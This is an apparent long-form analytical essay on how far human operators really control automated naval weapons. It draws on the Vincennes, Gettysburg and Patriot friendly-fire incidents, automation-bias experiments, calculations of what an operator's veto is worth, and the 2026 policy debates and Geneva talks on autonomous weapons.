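A submarine moving at eight knots takes two and a half hours to cover 20 nautical miles. The hypothetical formation's four sonar vessels raise about six alarms a day, so an operator can spend an hour on one contact without a queue forming. The operator is short of evidence rather than time, and can get more by ordering a USV to listen from another direction or send out a sonar pulse. A 20-knot vessel ten nautical miles away can arrive in half an hour.

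The crew has much less time to respond if the submarine attacks. A 50-knot torpedo launched from five nautical miles away reaches a stationary ship in six minutes, or a ship heading directly away at 30 knots in 15 minutes. If the submarine launches a sea-skimming missile instead, the crew again has 92 seconds or less. But in the hours before an attack, lack of time is a poor reason to let software choose when to fire at a suspected submarine.

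### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew had much more time to react than a sea-skimming missile would have allowed. The investigation found that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible attacker about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice.

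The crew faced other problems besides the airliner. Vincennes and another US warship were fighting Iranian gunboats, and Rogers had taken command of both ships. An Iranian patrol aircraft was flying to the west. One of the cruiser's guns jammed, so Rogers ordered a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the turn sent loose objects flying around the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew fought the ship.

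About three minutes after the first detection, a report spread through the room that the contact was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries aircraft by radio and reads their replies, had briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian code. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the plane had left late.

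Rogers got permission to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, then held off when it did. This gave him about two more minutes, but the information he received got worse. A sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, but the ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout the flight. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout on his own console, and the large screens that the commanders shared could not show altitude in real time.

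Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that they determined the decision to fire, since the first came only 20 to 30 seconds before it and an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal". A few more minutes would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because the crew had already failed for about four minutes to correct the label identifying it as an F-14.

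According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. A medical team suggested that the sailor who called out the altitude already expected an attack and unconsciously rejected numbers that did not fit. An operator of unmanned vessels who has been told to expect explosive boats could misread a fishing boat's course in the same way.

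Crist recommended that the Navy study stress in the crews of such complex ships and measure it in simulated battles. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* took the prospect of such a study as a tacit admission that things had gone wrong aboard the ship. The resulting research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, began in 1990. Its researchers put naval teams through simulated air-defence problems and developed displays that listed the evidence for and against a contact being hostile.

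For Flight 655, such a display might have listed the shared airfield, the unanswered warnings and the brief F-14 code as evidence of a threat. It might have listed the climb, the civilian code, the position inside a commercial air corridor and the absence of any fighter radar signal as evidence of a civilian flight. An officer can read two such lists in a few seconds. They would not have proved that the aircraft was harmless, but they would have made it harder for the crew to accept a shouted report over the ship's own measurements.

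### The Red Sea and the Gettysburg

Since late 2023, US crews have had to make such decisions repeatedly. By December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). That averages about one attempt every two days across the whole force, but the attempts were not evenly spaced. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting by December 2025, a Navy officer told reporters, and the fighting had exposed several faults in the Aegis software.

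The urgency also affects sailors who don't work at radar displays. In April 2025 the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman turned sharply at 30 knots to avoid a ballistic missile. Nobody had announced the turn, and sailors in the hangar had just untied a fighter to move it. The fighter's brakes failed and it rolled into the sea, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) recounts.

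On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, which was responsible for the Truman group's air defence, mistook two US F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. Within about a minute, it fired a missile at each. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

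Several sources of information had failed. IFF should have marked the jets as friendly, but it was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. People aboard the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

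The crew had little practice with the rest of the group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to air defence. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

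The investigators found that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The mistaken firing of the two missiles resulted from hours of missing data and a wrong belief about which aircraft were still flying, rather than from a single rushed moment.

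Once the firing began, though, nobody stopped it in time. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but the carrier group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so the order could only have prevented further shots. The delay is worrying for a navy that plans to let operators veto engagements, because people on the same radio network, with friendly pilots shouting at them, needed far longer to intervene than a 15-second veto would allow.

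The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF problem also affected other ships, so another crew might have made the same mistake.

Under stress, the crew of Vincennes misreported the airliner's altitude, which the ship's sensors had measured correctly. Software acting alone would not have made that error. On Gettysburg, some of the equipment failed and the crew trusted it. Software would have been missing the same IFF replies, and it could not have recognised a pilot's voice.

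### Rules that crews write before a battle

An Aegis crew can shorten the sequence by making some decisions in advance. The crew enters "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a track's range, height, course, speed, identity and IFF reply. According to Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Aegis can compare each track with these rules, classify it as hostile, choose a weapon and fire without further human action. Crews write rules for the threats they expect and should update them when the ship moves to another region.

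A simplified rule might cover any object that is flying below 100 metres, moving faster than 250 metres a second, heading to within two kilometres of the ship and not sending a friendly IFF reply. Flight 655 would not have met the first two conditions, since it was more than 4,000 metres up at the end and flying at just under 200 metres a second. The Super Hornets are harder to exclude, because a rule for the Red Sea also had to catch slow drones and could not require high speed. A jet coming in to land without a working IFF reply is low, slow and close to the ships, so it could match such a rule.

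In practice, the US Navy normally stops Aegis before the firing step. Besides the rules, a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch disables the missile launchers until a person turns it. Montgomery, a Navy commander, interviewed people who had operated the system and found two reasons for this. They thought a human, specifically the captain, should decide whether to kill. They also did not trust the system enough, partly because they did not fully understand how the rules would interact and partly because coastlines and the atmosphere can make a radar show false contacts or miss real ones.

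Montgomery thinks turning off automatic firing in peacetime will become dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. Her paper opens with an imaginary attack on the destroyer Nitze, whose crew has done this and has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. The scenario illustrates the possible consequences but not how likely such an attack is, and in peacetime a ship encounters far more airliners than missiles. A captain can turn automatic firing back on when the danger rises, but only if someone recognises the increased danger before the first missile arrives.

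The Phalanx depends less on human decisions. If it opens fire at two kilometres, a missile is less than seven seconds away at the lower speed and about two at the higher. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as designed to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. An operator can still break off an attack with a manual override, according to the training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar*. The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch the gun to automatic, and they have to keep friendly aircraft away while it is in that mode.

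The gun's limits also help keep the harm from a mistake brief and close to the ship, though a mistake can still kill people. The gun holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute at aircraft and missiles, so it runs out after about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

### From defending one ship to attacking from many vessels

The argument for automatic ship defence is that there is little time to respond, the weapon engages only a narrow kind of target, and a crew is present to switch it off. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, follows this reasoning. It proposes a minimum decision time for operators, because a person with less than a few seconds may simply approve whatever the system recommends, but it would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule.

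The precedent partly applies to the formation's four missile vessels. If one of them fires at a supersonic missile heading for the control ship, the target is just as recognisable and the time just as short. But the vessel is protecting a ship several kilometres away, so it needs accurate positions for both itself and the ship. A false satellite signal could shift the area it defends, and the ship's helicopters may be flying inside that area. The people who would notice a mistake also depend on a radio link that an enemy may be jamming.

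*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that copies of the same software can make the same mistake at the same moment, which different people rarely do. Suppose each of four missile vessels has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular ferry for an enemy. If their errors were independent, all four would fire at it once in 100 million cases. If they run the same software on the same fused track, all four could fire in one case out of 100, although the average number of wrong shots would be the same.

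A human who can halt the weapons limits that outcome, as CNAS thinks happened after the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, but the halt has to come quickly. If each of the four vessels could fire every ten seconds, a five-minute delay like the one on the Gettysburg that night would allow 120 shots, or every missile aboard if the vessels carried fewer. A small limit on the number of automatic shots would be a more dependable safeguard, although an enemy could exhaust it with decoys. CNAS also acknowledges the military argument for autonomous weapons, which is that they could react faster and keep fighting when communications fail.

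The precedents for letting software choose targets in an attack come from other weapons. CNAS (2021) describes an Army missile designed to release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. People selected the group, and each submunition then chose a vehicle within it. Heller (2023) writes that forces in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine have already used weapons with fully autonomous attack modes. Such weapons do not always use those modes, though, and Heller's Russian example, the Lancet drone, engages a target that someone selected beforehand. A group of tanks on a battlefield is also a much clearer target than one hostile boat in a fishing fleet.

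Lack of time is the weakest argument for automatic attacks on boats. The control ship's own radar gives 22 minutes' warning of a 35-knot boat. One operator could assess a dozen such boats in six minutes, with 16 minutes to spare. That margin disappears if the attackers hide among fishing boats and nobody recognises them until they are two nautical miles away. The operator then has less than three and a half minutes, enough for six assessments. A navy could therefore gain more time by inspecting suspicious boats farther out than by removing the officer who approves the shot.

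## Whether an operator's approval is a real check

An officer's approval makes a weapon safer only if the officer would stop a wrong shot. To do that, the officer needs information independent of the software's recommendation, time to use it, the skill to judge it and the freedom to refuse. If the software labels a boat hostile and proposes firing at it, but the display shows only a red symbol, the officer can disagree only by guessing. A camera picture is much more useful, but the officer needs time to open it, the knowledge to recognise fishing gear, and confidence that nobody will punish a decision to hold fire.

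Even people who spot a mistake may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts doubted 44% of the planted errors, but they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing an error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct rating (17%).

### Four reasons for approving a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which people had to pick a terrorist from a group of suspects. Nobody who worked unaided chose suspect C, but 35% of those told that an AI had chosen C did, and several said they did so because they thought AI doesn't make mistakes.

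An operator can approve a mistake for other reasons as well. Suppose the boat that the software labelled hostile is really a fishing boat:

| Reason for approving | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The camera showed nets, but the operator went by the software's label | Practice in disagreeing with the software |
| Complacency | The software had been right for weeks, so the operator had stopped opening the pictures | Test contacts during quiet watches |
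| Justified trust | The software had a good record in these waters and the picture was unclear | Better sensors |
| Overload | Five more proposals were waiting and the operator had no time to open the picture | More operators or fewer proposals |

Automation bias and complacency overlap, and a log of button presses would look the same in all four cases. A navy that assumes the cause is bias may send an overloaded operator for more training, which would not help.

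Automation bias can also make people miss something because the software raised no alert. An approval step does not protect against this. If the software labels an attacker as a fishing boat, it never proposes a shot, so the operator has nothing to approve or refuse.

People can also trust machines too little and reject their advice despite evidence that it is reliable, a tendency called algorithm aversion. An operator who rejects a correct missile warning can lose the ship.

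### The Patriot shootdowns

In automatic mode, the Patriot air defence system fires unless an operator stops it. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the display showed a British Tornado, descending towards its base, as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, and the crew fired, killing both airmen.

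The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). That is longer than the 15 seconds Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give for Patriot operators, but the crew had little to check the warning against. They could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also lacked the codes for one type of IFF, and the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

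The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so they didn't need to identify the aircraft better than the software could.

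Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping launchers on standby until somebody had taken a second look. This check failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the display. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's efforts to improve its crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

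The procedure put the tactical director between the warning and the shot, but the director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure. Two batteries had reported the F/A-18 as a missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If the same interference affected both, their agreement was no more reliable than a single report.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This had worked well against real missiles, as Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If Patriot had misclassified an aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 10,000, crews would have seen about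 four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of their warnings would have been wrong.

The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews trusted Patriot too much, but doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system for long periods. The general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with people at the controls.

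### Experiments on military recommendations

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden image. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

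People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to follow its advice than no knowledge.

Changing an answer does not necessarily show bias, because the advice was right about half the time. In five practice rounds without time pressure, people got an average of 2.65 right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested. The experiment is better evidence of who follows advice than of how often people follow it against their own judgement.

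*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and civilians 18.2%. The cadets had received military training and some teaching about AI, but they were also much better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for civilians. The researchers adjusted for this difference and still found a gap, but they could not show that training caused it.

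These figures overstate how well people checked the advice, because they leave out anyone who was wrong before seeing it and stayed wrong. With a weapon, those errors matter just as much as switching to a wrong answer. If the participants' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, the cadets would have accepted about 31% of the wrong recommendations (the 23% they would have got wrong anyway plus the 8% where they switched). Civilians would have accepted 66%. Time pressure probably made both groups do worse.

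Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians'. These figures seem far too high, because they apparently include everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, even people who had been right from the start. The cadets would have received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 trials, and at 77% accuracy they would already have been right in about 199 of those. A cadet therefore rejected a correction in only about 30 of the 229 cases counted as aversion.

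Expertise seems to help in other fields too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers, who had little reason to be careful. A naval operator has every reason to be careful but may still lack time or information.

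How carefully operators check may also depend on whether they must approve an action or can only veto it. In the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, people showed signs of automation bias when the software fired unless they vetoed it, although only three people used that version.

In recent military tests, software has produced recommendations much faster than people could check them. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the August 2025 experiment, software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. According to the Pentagon's account, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. One person checking 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

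In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, although a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. A commander choosing from thousands of options must be able to spot a bad one near the top of the list, even without checking them all. The speed and validity figures do not measure how often people spotted bad options.

### Ten wrong recommendations out of 200

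Suppose the software in the imaginary formation recommends 200 engagements over a campaign, and 10 of them (5%) are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the errors lets two wrong shots through, and one who catches 20% lets eight through.

Operators also refuse some correct recommendations. The experts in EduPanel doubted 10% of the AI's correct ratings, and at that rate an operator here would refuse 19 of 190 correct recommendations. The table applies this rate to every operator who checks, and also includes the experts' 44% rate of catching errors. Rating videos is very different from identifying boats, so these are only plausible figures for a careful human reviewer.

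| Operator | Wrong shots stopped | Wrong shots fired | Correct shots refused | Correct shots refused per wrong shot stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Catches 20% of errors | 2 | 8 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Catches 44% of errors | 4.4 | 5.6 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 8 | 2 | 19 | 2.4 |

With the best operator, the check is worthwhile if a wrong shot does more than 2.4 times as much harm as refusing a correct one. That is easily true for a suspicious boat ten miles away, because the crew can look again before it gets close. But when a missile is seconds from the ship, refusing a correct shot could kill far more people than a wrong shot would.

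Checking also delays the 171 correct shots that the operator approves. During a ten-second check, a 35-knot boat gets 180 metres closer and a missile flying at 300 metres a second gets three kilometres closer.

The catch rate alone can be misleading. An operator who refused every fifth recommendation without looking would catch 20% of the errors on average, but would also refuse 38 correct shots. To find out whether operators are checking, a navy has to measure both the share of errors they catch and the share of correct shots they refuse.

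More accurate software can make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If better software made only four wrong recommendations out of 200, but operators caught 40% of them instead of 80%, an average of 2.4 wrong shots would get through, slightly more than the two before.

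### Do people and software err less together?

If software is wrong 5% of the time and an operator independently misses 20% of its errors, only 1% of the recommendations lead to a wrong shot. This reduction in errors is the best argument for keeping the operator. People also know things that sensors don't measure, such as when a friendly patrol is due back, but they can be mistaken, as the crew of Gettysburg were about which aircraft were still flying.

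An experiment with court files supports combining human reviewers with AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time than reviewers without one. Because this comparison is with people working alone, it doesn't show that the reviewers improved on the software.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) offers more direct evidence that people can catch what software misses. A person working with a team of AI agents caught only 12% of the agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. But the person often noticed problems that required scientific judgement or looking at the results, while the agents tended to find faults in code and logs. Even a low catch rate can be valuable if no software would find those errors.

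The operator and software together can still make more mistakes in total than the software alone. In the example, the best operator lets two wrong shots through and refuses 19 correct ones, making 21 mistakes instead of the software's ten. To reduce the total, this operator would have to refuse fewer than eight correct shots, or about 4% of them.

The benefit also disappears if the operator sees only the software's conclusion, has too little time to look at anything else, or is worse than the software at the task. Hawley has warned about Patriot's automatic mode for decades, but he still thinks defending against large numbers of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because people who intervene too often could not keep up.

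When software speeds up planning, a navy can use some of the time saved to have a person check the plan. Plans that once took minutes or tens of minutes to write now take tens of seconds, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*. If software cuts planning from ten minutes to 30 seconds, a commander could spend two minutes examining the plan and still finish more than seven minutes sooner.

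### Remedies for too much trust

Showing operators how the software reached a recommendation may help them more than showing how confident it is. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, operators whose displays didn't show uncertainty tended to treat all probabilities alike, which suggests that showing confidence could help. But information about confidence did not make people more accurate in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, where they chose unmanned vehicles for missions with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. They were more accurate when they could see how the adviser had reached its recommendation.

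Confidence figures are also useful only if they are accurate. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. A navy should therefore check that about nine in ten recommendations marked "90%" are right.

Raw sensor data lets the operator judge a recommendation independently, but too much of it can hide errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had a long log of an AI agent's steps missed small but important errors. A control ship's display might work better if it showed the latest camera picture and the two or three facts that most influenced the recommendation. In the Tornado case, seeing "no IFF reply" and "descending towards us" might have reminded the crew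 how many friendly aircraft would fit the same description.

Another approach is to ask for the operator's own view before showing the software's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends asking people to record a reason when they agree with the software as well as when they disagree. Asking for the operator's view first makes sense because people rely more on AI when they have had little time to look at a case beforehand, according to studies summarised in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026). Those studies also found that people are less likely to accept advice blindly when they have enough time to consider it. But some of the cadets still switched to wrong answers after giving their own, so this is only a partial remedy. It is practical for identifying boats, but an officer with less than ten seconds to respond to a supersonic missile doesn't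 have time to answer twice.

A navy can insert known false contacts to keep operators alert, as Mackie, Wylie and Smith did with sonar. It can also use them to measure how many errors operators catch. If an operator catches 22 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 44%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The planted errors have to be realistic, because a test with obvious mistakes would overstate how well operators catch errors. In EduPanel, experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

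A second person helps most if that person has different information, because two people looking at the same faulty track may make the same mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have gained more from a working link to battalion headquarters than from another person at their display. If either of two operators can refuse a shot, and each independently catches 44% of errors, together they would catch 69%. About three of the ten wrong shots would then get through instead of between five and six, but the operators would also refuse 36 correct shots instead of 19.

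Training can improve judgement, but it takes time. After 2003, the Army added similar incidents to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short and that soldiers often left the job before they became truly proficient. Crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases, so that operators learn when the software is likely to be wrong, rather than drills on which buttons to press.

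### Who gets the blame

Investigators treated the two Patriot shootdowns differently. In the Tornado case, US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to the military's summary, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch.

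Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted. The board thought the director had enough evidence to stop the missile, but Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Dennis White, the pilot's father and a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible" (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

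The Navy removed the captain of Gettysburg from command in January 2025 and has declined to say what other action it took, according to Air Force Times. The Navy has sometimes been too quick to put most of the blame on crews. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), it initially blamed the crew when the destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, but later investigations also pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering how it would affect its users.

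One reason to hold operators responsible is that some would check less carefully if they could never face consequences for approving a bad shot. An operator who has a clear picture of a fishing boat, plenty of time and the authority to refuse should answer for approving the shot. But Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officials set procedures instructing people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officials are at fault.

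Operators also usually don't set their own workload. If the 200 recommendations arrived in one hour and each took 30 seconds to check, one operator could check at most 120. Approving the other 80 without checking them would let through about four of the ten errors, however hard the operator worked. Whoever assigned that workload and expected an answer to every recommendation bears much of the responsibility for those four errors.

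To judge such a case fairly, investigators need to know what was on the display, how long the operator looked at it and how many proposals were waiting. The system should record these along with the approval itself.

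## What counts as human control of weapons

No treaty defines how much human control a weapon needs. The law of war (international humanitarian law) applies to all weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions, such as verifying what they are about to hit. They must also avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Governments disagree about how much of this work a person must do, and how close to the moment of firing.

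### Three standards

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. According to Breaking Defense, the directive bans no particular weapon.

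The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons appeared in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend the crewed ship they are mounted on against sudden attacks are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend unmanned vessels since 2023.

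These rules may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary, warning that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that led an ally to restrict American access to its bases. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

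Meaningful human control is a contested standard for how much human judgement the use of a weapon requires. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to governments in November. On most readings, the user must understand how the weapon behaves, have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and be able to intervene in time.

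The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for human control in 2018. The weapon's behaviour has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person has to understand what the weapon can do and be answerable for the result. A boat that keeps attacking a crew who have surrendered fails the first test, because surrender is a reason to stop and the software cannot recognise it.

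The ICRC's own proposals are more concrete. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict all the others in several ways:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and missiles
- **Area, duration and scale:** small enough for a person to judge a specific attack
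- **Situation:** only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- **Supervision:** a person can intervene in time and switch the weapon off

A naval commander could write such limits into an order. For example, the order might allow a missile vessel to fire up to four missiles at enemy frigates inside a marked area until 14:30. An investigator could later check whether the vessel had stayed within the order, but would find it much harder to check whether somebody's judgement was "appropriate" or "meaningful".

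The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and leaves out software that only advises people. A navy could therefore escape the ICRC's limits by adding an approval button, even if the operator pressed it every time. Automation bias and overload make such routine approval a realistic danger. Meaningful human control is the better standard for identifying it, because that standard depends on what the operator knew and could do.

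### The Geneva talks in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the United States and Russia weakened a report before the treaty's expert group adopted it in September 2026. Løvold favours a treaty and criticises both countries in his account of the November review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

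The majority gave up most of this in the last night of talks. A draft from about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which Russia reportedly objected to. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write "an instrument", and governments will decide later whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

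The United States argued for voluntary norms at the conference, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Britain said in 2022 that weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable, but it has long preferred guidance on existing law to a new treaty.

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on a very narrowly defined class of them. In papers for the Geneva talks, it described the weapons it would prohibit as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A boat with a working cancel command would fall outside that ban even if nobody had time to use it.

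Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, counts 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one.

The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out the largest navies, but could still make it harder for their allies to host or buy such weapons.

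### Is a fast attack by many vessels under human control?

The argument that it is not has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lawful attack requires judgements about the particular situation.
2. Those judgements need a person with information and time.
3. One operator of many vessels in a fast fight has neither.
4. Such attacks are therefore not under human control.

The ICRC supports the first premise by pointing out that the status of a person or object can change. A trawler becomes a target if its crew starts laying mines, and a warship stops being one when its crew surrenders, so relying on a database of ship types would give the wrong answer in both cases.

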